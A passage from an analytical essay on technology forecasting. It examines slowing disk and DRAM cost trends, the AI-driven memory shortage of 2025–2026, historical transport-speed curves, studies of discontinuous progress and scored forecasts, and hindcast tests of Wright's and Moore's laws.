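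Three years later, MIRI found that disk prices had been comparatively flat since the floods and concluded that a natural disaster had slowed the trend, "at least for now". That conclusion was reasonable at the time but looks wrong today, because the factories recovered within about a year and the old rate never came back. Backblaze paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, so storage per dollar doubled every 4.6 years.

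The floods can explain little of the slowdown. If they had delayed progress by two full years and it had then resumed at the old pace, the price of a gigabyte would have fallen from 4.3 cents before the floods to about 0.05 cents in 2022. Backblaze actually paid more than 25 times that.

The more important cause was physical. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. To fit more bits in, engineers need smaller grains, but ordinary heat can flip the magnetisation of a very small grain and erase the data. A magnetically harder material resists this, but the drive's write head isn't strong enough to record on it. To solve this, the industry developed drives that heat each spot with a laser while writing. Seagate, one of the three remaining manufacturers, began shipping such drives in volume only around 2024, many years later than planned. Meanwhile, flash memory took over in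 laptops, which removed much of the demand that had funded better disks.

#### A projection for 2020

In a 2009 paper, Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim looked at what might replace hard disks. To compare the alternatives with future disks, they projected that if progress continued at about 40% a year, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40 by 2020.

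In 2020, drives of that description held 2 terabytes, a twentieth of the forecast capacity. They cost around $70, or $35 per terabyte, compared with the forecast $1. Large desktop and server drives were cheaper per terabyte but still cost about $20.

Two-platter drives held about 640 gigabytes in 2009, so their capacity actually grew by about 11% a year, rather than the 40% Kryder and Kim assumed. The difference is easy to miss over one year, but over eleven years 40% growth produces a 40-fold gain, compared with a threefold gain at 11%. Kryder and Kim stated their assumption, and nothing in the price data of 2009 contradicted it. But a reader who relied on it to predict whether flash would replace disks in laptops would have got the wrong answer.

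### DRAM since the late 1990s

Growth in DRAM capacity slowed earlier and more gradually. A textbook that MIRI quotes says that manufacturers quadrupled chip capacity every three years for two decades. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. The doubling time therefore rose from 1.5 years to 2 and then to 4.

The fall in memory prices also slowed, but later. In Bryant and O'Hallaron's series, a megabyte of DRAM cost $8,000 in 1980, 10 cents in 2005 and 6 cents in 2010. Capacity per dollar doubled every 1.5 years up to 2005, then grew at a rate that would take almost seven years to double it. The price decline of SRAM, the faster memory built into processors, had already slowed around 1990.

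Each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. As cells get narrower, engineers have to make the capacitors taller, which makes them harder to manufacture with each generation.

#### The price rise of 2025–2026

DRAM prices began to climb in autumn 2025. Manufacturers sell most memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with large buyers monthly or quarterly. A 16-gigabit (2-gigabyte) chip of the current DDR5 type cost about $8.70 in October 2025, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. A year later it cost about $52, the tenth monthly record in a row, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026).

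An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $2.90 in June 2016, when the research firm TrendForce's price service began tracking it, and $27.50 in October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *10月DRAM价格再创新高！* (2026). That is about 9.5 times as much, and all of the increase has come since 2023, when the chip sold for about $1.30. Manufacturers are moving away from DDR4, which probably made the increase larger.

A broader measure gives a smaller rise. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. If capacity per dollar normally doubles every four years, the increase reversed almost nine years of progress.

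The cause is demand from AI data centres. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, reports that making one bit of HBM uses up the capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory. Making more HBM therefore leaves less ordinary memory for other buyers, even when factories run at full capacity. In late 2025, cloud companies also began ordering much more ordinary server memory, both to train AI models and to run them for users.

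Professional forecasters underestimated this price rise even a few weeks ahead. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), published four weeks into the fourth quarter of 2025, raised the firm's forecast for that quarter's increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reports that TrendForce first forecast a 55–60% increase for the next quarter, then raised its forecast to 90–95% by early February.

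#### What producers expect

The three big memory manufacturers expect the shortage to last. SK hynix says it could persist through 2030 and has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to continue through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years, and some of its contracts run to 2031 (The Tribune, *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*).

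These companies profit when customers fear a shortage and sign early, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But they also know how long a factory takes to build. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, the chairman of SK hynix's parent group said in March 2026 that the supply of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, was more than 20% below demand and that adding more takes four to five years. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that Counterpoint expects output to grow by about 7.5% a year, whereas closing the gap would take about 12% a year for two years. Two years at 12% adds 25% to output, just enough to make up a 20% shortfall if demand doesn't grow, but demand will grow if AI companies keep building.

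TrendForce now forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices will rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, the 2027 rises would make prices 8–31% higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. Given how far the firm's forecasts missed in 2025, that range should be much wider in both directions.

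### A shock or a trend break?

DRAM's slower progress since the late 1990s is a trend break. It has lasted for more than two decades, affects chip capacity as well as price, and has a physical cause. The price jump of 2025–2026 looks much more like a temporary shock, though probably a long one.

The best evidence for this is the manufacturers' profits. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion, according to Ganglani, so its costs were 21.3 trillion. A year earlier, its profit margin was 47%. At that margin, the same costs would have produced revenue of about 40 trillion won, so SK hynix could charge about 60% less and still match its margin from 2025, already a very good year. Prices are high because buyers are bidding for a supply that can't grow quickly. If memory had become much harder to make, costs would have risen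 along with prices. Margins this high also give every manufacturer a reason to add capacity.

The Korea Herald's *Memory giants race to expand AI chip capacity* reports that SK hynix plans to double its capacity within five years, and that the industry's first meaningful new capacity should arrive in the second half of 2027. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 3% to 8% in a year. DRAM prices have surged and fallen before. The DDR4 chip that costs $27.50 today peaked at about $8.20 in 2018, then lost two-thirds of its price by the end of 2019. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors who worry about a repeat.

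The market for flash storage, where prices rose in the same boom, may already be weakening. Kwon (2026) reports in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for 2027 while supply is set to grow by 25–30%, and that TrendForce expects contract prices for all kinds of flash to be falling by the second quarter. Some of these companies also cut their DRAM orders, but North American buyers took the supply they gave up.

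The disk industry's history is a reason for caution about DRAM. In 2012 the floods were so obvious that almost nobody noticed the underlying rate of progress had changed at about the same time. A fall in DRAM prices therefore won't be enough to show that the earlier trend has resumed. Prices will almost certainly fall at some point, and in a glut they may drop below the cost of production for a while, which would look like a strong recovery.

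The production cost of a bit of DRAM, averaged over a full cycle of shortage and glut, would be more informative. If that cost keeps falling at its earlier rate while margins return to normal, 2025–2026 was a shock. If prices settle well above the old path with ordinary margins, memory has become more expensive to make and the trend has broken again. Slowing price rises are weak evidence on their own, because capped prices can stop rising even while the shortage gets worse. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* explains that long-term contracts now cap prices on almost half of the DRAM that customers buy.

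A five-year price forecast made during a shortage depends heavily on which price it starts from. If capacity per dollar doubles every four years from the October 2025 price, a 16-gigabit chip will cost about $3.70 in October 2030. If it improves at the same rate from the October 2026 price, the chip will cost $26, about seven times as much.

### When a stalled component holds computation back

Designers made up for stalled clock speeds by using their growing supply of transistors to do more work in parallel, and customers had plenty of work that could be split up this way. A stalled component becomes a limit when designers can't replace it with more of something else, because the alternative is too expensive or too slow.

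Sharma reports a TrendForce estimate that memory made up about 20% of a laptop's hardware cost at the start of 2026. If the price of that memory never fell again and every other part became free, the laptop would still cost a fifth of what it does now, so its computation per dollar could rise at most fivefold unless the processor did more work with the same memory. In practice, gains slow well before that limit, because a part whose price has stopped falling takes up a larger share of the cost every year.

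The speed limit arises because a processor can't calculate with data it hasn't received. If a program performs a certain number of operations on each byte it fetches from memory, its speed is the lower of two figures:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bytes fetched per second × operations per byte)

Between the second version of Google's TPU, an AI chip released in 2017, and the seventh, released in 2025, peak speed rose 50-fold but memory speed rose only 12-fold. The second version could perform 46 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fetch 600 billion bytes a second from memory. The seventh can perform 2,300 trillion operations and fetch 7.4 trillion bytes. A program that does 500 operations per byte gets the full 50-fold gain. Memory speed limits a program that does 50 operations per byte to 30 trillion operations a second on the older chip and about 370 trillion on the newer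 one, so it gets only a 12-fold gain. A graph of peak operations per dollar would show the same progress for both programs.

The second program is closer to how people use AI. When a language model writes a reply for a single user, the chip must fetch every number in the model from memory for each word or part of a word, and it does only about one operation per byte fetched. Engineers call this problem the memory wall. Serving many users at once lets the chip do more work with each fetch, but keeping track of all the conversations takes more memory.

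By raising costs, the shortage is now pushing chip designers towards the same limit. Nvidia is reportedly considering eight layers of memory instead of twelve in the HBM stacks of a coming AI chip, the Rubin Ultra, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. The same supply of DRAM would then be enough for 50% more processors, each with a third less memory. Total peak computation would rise by half, but customers whose models barely fit in memory today would gain much less, because total memory would stay the same.

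## Transport speed and other long series outside computing

The top speed of crewed vehicles stopped rising in 1969. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s had expected transport speeds to keep rising because, as ships, trains and planes each approached a top speed, a faster kind of vehicle had always come along. Kurzweil makes the same argument about computing. He expects it to keep growing as each new technology takes over from the last, much as designers added cores when clock speeds stalled.

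### One curve over many vehicles

Forecasters call such a line an envelope curve. It touches the S-curve of each kind of vehicle in turn. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* describes it as connecting the tangents of those curves.

The Americans Ralph Lenz and Robert Ayres helped turn trend curves into a formal method. In his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, Lenz (1959) set out to replace intuition with stated procedures. He also forecast the speed of transport aircraft from that of combat aircraft, which had reached each speed some years earlier. Ayres (1969), a physicist, brought such methods to corporate and government planners in *Technological forecasting and long-range planning* and became the best-known advocate of envelope curves.

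An envelope curve lets a forecaster project transport speed without knowing what the next vehicle will be. An engineer who studies propeller planes can see why they will never pass the speed of sound, but may overlook the jet. However, the next vehicle may not arrive when the curve requires it, and the same weakness applies to Kurzweil's takeovers in computing.

The slope depends on the time between new vehicles as well as on their speeds. If each new vehicle is four times as fast as the last and arrives 50 years after it, speed doubles every 25 years. But if the time between vehicles also halves at each step, the line reaches infinite speed within a century, the same kind of singularity that Nagy and colleagues calculated for computing.

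G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, took this to an extreme. His curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961) began with a man running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC and a horse at 30 mph in 2000 BC. The table below starts with his figure for ships and uses his speeds and dates up to 1952. The last two rows add the first crewed orbit and the fastest Apollo flight.

| From | To | Time for speed to double |
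| --- | --- | --- |
| Ship, 40 mph (1800) | Train, 128 mph (1905) | 63 years |
| Train, 128 mph (1905) | Plane, 500 mph (about 1938) | 17 years |
| Plane, 500 mph (about 1938) | Plane, 1,300 mph (1952) | 10 years |
| Plane, 1,300 mph (1952) | First crewed orbit, 17,500 mph (1961) | 2.4 years |
| First crewed orbit, 17,500 mph (1961) | Apollo 10, 24,791 mph (1969) | 16 years |

Some of the early figures are doubtful, since no ship of 1800 came near 40 mph. With a more realistic 15 mph, the first doubling time would be 34 years instead of 63, and doubling times would still shrink in every period up to 1961.

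Stine's curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He then tried a reversed logarithmic scale for time, which stretches recent years and squeezes distant ones, but the curve still bent upwards. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this might be too cautious.

An ordinary exponential forecast would also have failed, but later. If the speed of crewed vehicles had kept doubling every 2.4 years after 1961, it would have reached the speed of light around 1998.

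#### The forecast that came true

Stine had reason to trust the curve because its early predictions had been accurate. He reports that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959.

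But Sputnik carried no crew, whereas the earlier points on the curve were horses, trains and crewed planes. If uncrewed objects count, the early part of the curve should include artillery. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells at about 3,600 mph in 1918, much faster than any plane of the time, and including those shells would make growth up to 1957 look much slower. The account also comes from an enthusiast writing after the event, so we don't know what other forecasts the same officers made.

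Expert forecasts in those years varied in accuracy. According to the introduction to Stine's essay in a science fiction anthology, *Look* magazine polled scientists at the start of 1958 and put the first trip to the Moon in the 1990s. Two years later, *Look* repeated the poll and correctly predicted men in orbit by the end of 1961 and a man on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. By then experts could see which rockets were under construction. The speed curve did not include that information, and it was useless for forecasting the 21 years to 1982.

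In *STINE*, a mailing-list post, the critic Damien Broderick (1997) objected to joining the vehicles together at all, calling the trend curves "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". That goes a little too far, because any graph that runs from mechanical calculators to AI chips also joins disparate technologies, and computing did continue. But he was right that the curve gives no reason for the next vehicle to exist. Stine never gave up on the approach. When Broderick asked him about the forecasts in the 1990s, he replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

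### Speeds since the 1960s

Apollo 10's crew set the record for human speed in May 1969, on the way back from the Moon. NASA scheduled Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since Apollo, for 2026, with a planned return speed of about 25,000 mph. Such a flight can only match the old record or beat it slightly, because Earth's gravity largely determines how fast a capsule returns from the Moon.

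Uncrewed probes could extend the speed curve, but their speeds are not directly comparable with those of vehicles measured relative to the Earth. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in December 2024, mostly by falling towards the Sun. NASA measures that speed relative to the Sun, and the Earth itself moves at 67,000 mph by the same measure.

Airliner speeds levelled off even earlier. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 mph and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 575 mph, so speed had doubled every 14 or 15 years. Today's long-haul planes, such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, cruise at about 560 mph. If speed had kept doubling at the earlier rate, a flight from London to New York in 2026 would take about 14 minutes.

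Concorde was the exception, carrying passengers at about 1,350 mph from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the planes entered airline service, and no supersonic airliner has replaced them. The American company Boom is developing one, but at its planned speed of 1.7 times the speed of sound, it would be slower than Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound.

### Why the curve flattened

#### Drag and fuel

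A plane's fuel use per mile depends heavily on its lift-to-drag ratio, the weight it can hold up for each unit of air resistance. Below the speed of sound, a faster plane can fly higher, where the air is thinner, and keep a good ratio. This let jets fly much faster than propeller planes at a bearable cost. Close to the speed of sound (Mach 1), air can't move out of the way in time, so shock waves form and drag rises abruptly. A Boeing 747 had a ratio of about 17, while Concorde had a ratio of about 7 at Mach 2.

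Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, compared this obstacle to a chasm that travellers on a flat plain notice only when they come close. People had assumed that planes would get faster more or less smoothly as engines became more powerful. He reported that Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its slower rivals and lost money despite premium fares and massive subsidies for building the planes.

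Military planes passed the speed of sound and kept setting records until 1976, when an American SR-71 flew at 2,193 mph. Airliners stopped getting faster long before engineers ran out of ways to speed them up, because most passengers would not pay for the speed that governments paid for.

Spacecraft face steeper costs. To change its speed by Δv, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed vₑ must start with this many times its final mass:

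starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(Δv/vₑ)

Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km per second, including losses to gravity and drag, and the best chemical rockets have exhaust speeds of about 4.5 km per second. The ratio of the rocket's fueled mass to its empty mass must therefore be about 8. Doubling Δv squares the ratio to about 65, and tripling it gives more than 500. Each equal increase in speed multiplies the fuel needed, so if speed grew exponentially, fuel would have to grow far faster.

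#### Noise and demand

A supersonic plane also creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, and Concorde ended up flying mostly over the Atlantic. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove the ban, but removing it would not reduce the fuel that supersonic flight requires.

Passengers also gain less from each increase in speed. London to New York is about 3,450 miles, which takes 6.2 hours at 560 mph and 2.6 hours at Concorde's speed. An infinitely fast plane would save only another 2.6 hours, and travellers would still have to get to the airport. The benefits of more computing have no such obvious limit, because people who can buy twice as much usually find larger problems to run. This is probably the best reason to expect growth in computation per dollar to last longer than growth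 in speed did, although demand doesn't guarantee that engineers can supply the growth.

#### The rising cost of improvement

Ayres thought that progress in any field gets harder as engineers use up the opportunities a breakthrough opened. His main numerical example is oil refining. The first process for breaking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the yield. Its 1922 successor cost $7 million and improved performance by 22%, the 1936 process cost $11 million and improved it by 35%, and the 1942 process cost $15 million and improved it by 25%. Performance didn't improve after 1942.

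These figures support his argument less clearly than he suggests. The first two successors each cost roughly $0.3 million per percentage point of improvement, and the third cost about $0.6 million. Most of the increase came in a single step after 1913, so a planner in 1936 who looked only at the two latest processes would have seen no sign that progress was about to stop.

A smooth trend can also have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, but making steel in bulk requires more than 1,540°C. Ayres points out that raising a furnace from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little, whereas going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C made cheap steel possible, along with the industries that used it. Someone with a perfect forecast of furnace temperatures would not have foreseen this change without knowing about the threshold.

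### Jumps ahead of the trend

Long trends can also fail through a discontinuity, a single jump that puts a series years ahead of its earlier path. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 series to find out how often technology makes such jumps, as evidence about whether AI might.

They started with inventions that seemed abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one they chose a measure that had historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then judged what the earlier trend had been and converted every new record into years of progress at the old rate. For a straight-line trend, the calculation is:

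size of jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ yearly rate − years since the old record

For example, the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the airspeed record from 822 mph to 1,132 mph in March 1956, after decades in which the record had climbed by about 16 mph a year. At that rate, the gain of 310 mph equals just over 19 years of progress, and subtracting the seven months since the last record leaves about 19. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the records.

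AI Impacts called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record broke from it.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series with such a jump, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |

The 14 large, robust jumps came from only ten events, because some events caused jumps in more than one series. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, a shorter summary from 2020, adds that five other events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years.

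The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced one of the largest jumps. Until then, a message crossed the ocean no faster than a ship, and ships had improved slowly for centuries. The cable brought a gain in speed equal to 2,085 years of progress at the old rate. It failed within weeks, and a second cable, opened in 1866, counted as a jump of 1,335 years.

Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, but the evidence on cost is weak. A forecaster who tracked only the cost of explosives might have missed this major advance.

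#### How the measure affects the count

The size of a jump can depend on which curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which steepens towards a singularity. The ship's size also did not predict growth over the following decades, since shipbuilders took about 40 years to build a larger one.

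Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them much easier to find in slow trends. In a series that grows by 1% a year, a record 2.7 times the old one counts as a jump of about 100 years. On Jurvetson's graph, where growth averages 46% a year, a 100-year jump would require an improvement by a factor of about 10^16. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in telecommunications performance or in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. This doesn't show that progress in fast-moving fields is smooth, because if a quantity doubles every year, a machine 500 times better than the last one would still fall short of a ten-year jump.

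Some jumps came with faster growth that didn't last, so a forecaster who extended the new rate would have overestimated later speeds. AI Impacts found that the airspeed record rose by 129 mph a year after the Fairey Delta 2, compared with 16 before. At that pace it would have passed 8,000 mph by now, but the SR-71's record from 1976 still stands. When jet cars arrived in the 1960s, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 mph a year to 164, but the current record of 763 mph dates from 1997.

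#### The choice of series

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 series, or 32%. The group deliberately looked for series that seemed likely to have one, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often technologies jump. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. Even that bound could be wrong for a particular series, because the group studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

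The figure for individual records is more useful to forecasters. Only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, even in a collection biased towards them, but these jumps accounted for 14% of progress in the average series. A forecaster who assumes that the next record will be close to the trend will usually be right, but will occasionally be off by centuries of progress at the trend's rate.

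### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank where Ayres also worked, published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list is one of the few large sets of long-range technology forecasts that anyone has scored. Richard Albright assessed it in a 2002 journal article.

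*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright assessed the forecasts. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 ("What?") meant "what were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

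About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

The threshold was so strict that a forecast could fail even if most of the judges thought it had come true. For example, five scores of 2 and three scores of 3 would average 2.4, and the forecast would fail. The scale also mixes accuracy with surprise, because a correct but obvious forecast would not deserve a "Bingo". Still, when the futurist Andy Hines reviewed the list himself, he found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened and another 25% were close.

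Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser notes that they also gave 25 "less likely" possibilities even odds, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the items on the main list probabilities above 83%, even if the 90–95% figure is read more loosely.

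It is harder to say whether 45% is a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of an earlier set of American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that experts predicted their own fields no better than other people did. The two sets probably differ in difficulty, but Kahn and Wiener's 45% looks ordinary beside the result Wise found.

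#### Why computing did better

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends in the underlying technologies. As computing became more capable, it allowed more complex uses, and as it became cheaper, more people could experiment and contribute, which kept the trends going. He advised forecasters to look for other fields with similar trends.

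The explanation is plausible, and the history of computer chess gives it some support. In 1987 Ayres cited chess as a problem that enthusiasts had underestimated. Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would beat the best human players within ten years, but Ayres wrote that progress had slowed and nobody was predicting a date any more. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. AI Impacts found no large jump in program ratings between 1987 and 1997, so the win came from steady progress rather than a surprise breakthrough, though the ratings series was only three years old in 1987.

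The consultancy BryceTech reviewed a broader collection of old long-range forecasts and found that those based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion.

But a forecaster who followed Albright's advice in 1967 and looked for fields with sustained rises in capability and falling costs would have chosen aerospace as well as computing. Planes had been getting faster for more than 60 years, air travel was getting cheaper, and Britain and France were already building Concorde. By Albright's scoring, half or more of the aerospace forecasts failed.

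Picking the best of nine fields after scoring them also exaggerates the difference. Suppose each field had 11 forecasts and every forecast had a 45% chance of success. A given field would have about a 1.5% chance of getting at least nine right, but the chance that at least one of the nine fields would do so is about 13%. The real fields did not all have the same number of forecasts, so this is only a rough guide. Computing probably was more predictable than most fields, but the evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 80% and 50% suggests.

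The forecasts also didn't test a growth rate. "Pervasive business use of computers" would have come true whether computation per dollar had doubled every year or every three years. Kahn and Wiener deserve credit for foreseeing the direction of computing, but their success is little evidence that anyone can extend a curve 33 years and get the right number.

#### Trends that survived

Selection affects every argument from a famous long trend, because people rarely publish century-long graphs of things that stopped improving. If 100 technologies each have a 30% chance per decade that their growth will stall, about 17 will still be on trend after 50 years. A person who sees only those 17 graphs will conclude that such trends hardly ever fail. But each still has a 30% chance of stalling in the next decade, so about five will stall.

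Stine's 1961 essay gives a small sample of trends chosen before their outcomes were known. Besides speed, he discussed rising curves for life expectancy, population, the energy one person can control and the number of circuits in computers. He expected all of them to shoot towards infinity before 2000.

| Curve | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of crewed vehicles | Near-infinite by 1982 | No substantial increase since 1969 |
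| Life expectancy | People born after 2000 live forever, barring accidents | It kept rising, but slowly |
| Population | No room left on Earth early in the 21st century | Growth peaked at over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1% |
| Energy under one person's control | The output of the Sun by 1981 | Nothing remotely close |
| Circuits in a computer | Four billion, his figure for the brain, possibly by 1970 | About 15 years late, if one bit of memory counts as a circuit |

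Of these curves, only the one for computer circuits kept growing exponentially for the rest of the century. Someone drawing up the list today would naturally start with it and could cite its decades of growth as evidence that such curves last. In 1961 it was one of several curves that looked equally unstoppable, and Stine gave the most attention to speed.

The sample is too small to estimate how often trends fail, and Stine chose his curves because they were rising quickly. A fairer test would score forecasts for many technologies, whether or not they kept improving, and would include products that hardly got cheaper as well as solar panels and computer chips.

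## Forecasts tested on the past records of more than fifty technologies

Researchers can use old records to test a forecasting method without waiting twenty years for the results. In hindcasting, they choose a past date, fit a trend using only the data from before that date, and score the resulting forecast against what happened next. With memory prices from 1970 to 2000, for example, they could forecast every later year from 1980, then repeat the process from 1981 onward. One series can produce hundreds of forecasts this way.

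This is a harder test than a good fit, because a flexible curve can follow accidents in the past that won't recur.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas that other researchers had proposed, using data on the yearly production and inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to aluminium and beer. The data for each technology cover between 10 and 39 years.

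| Law | What determines the cost |
| --- | --- |
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | Everything produced so far |
| Wright, lagged | Everything produced up to the previous year |
| Goddard | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and everything produced before it |
| Nordhaus | The date and everything produced so far |

"Moore's law" here means that the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aeroplanes by Theodore Wright. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

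cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

With w = 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Under Goddard's law, costs fall because of economies of scale instead, so they depend only on the current year's production.

The hindcasts produced 37,745 errors, each the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. The square root of the error's size started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew roughly linearly, by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. The paper describes this as growth of 2.5% a year, which is easy to misread as forecasts getting only 2.5% worse each year. In terms of cost, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty.

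Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's did worse at short horizons, and the formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Cumulative production usually rises with time, so a short data series can't separate their effects on progress.

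Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### Why Wright's law barely beats Moore's

The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, cost must also follow Wright's law, with w = m/g. For example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the price of solar panels fell at a logarithmic rate of 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. The ratio, 0.38, matches the paper's direct estimate of w and means that the price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

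Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law again on 51 technologies. For the Wright's law forecasts, they used the true production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this advantage, those forecasts were only slightly better than the ones from Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

Future production figures help so little because cumulative production grows very smoothly. A bad year for sales hardly changes the total ever made. If production grows by 10% a year on average and its growth rate varies by 10 percentage points, the paper's formula implies that the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. A forecaster who knows the total therefore has little more information than one who knows only the date.

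The laws will give different forecasts if production growth changes. If the growth of cumulative solar production slowed from 31.8% a year to 10%, Wright's law would predict a price fall of about 32% over ten years, whereas Moore's law would still predict a fall of 70%.

The two laws also have different implications for policy. If Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. But low prices also increase sales, so the causation could run the other way. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link, and the laws' similar accuracy in hindcasts can't establish it.

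For a new technology, it isn't even clear what to count as production. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, studied electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. There are two main types, and manufacturers in China and the West have partly separate supply chains. If a forecast uses one learning curve for all electrolysers, selling only the first type lowers the predicted cost of the second too, which wouldn't happen with separate curves. Atouife and Jenkins found that such choices lead to widely different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

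### A random walk with drift

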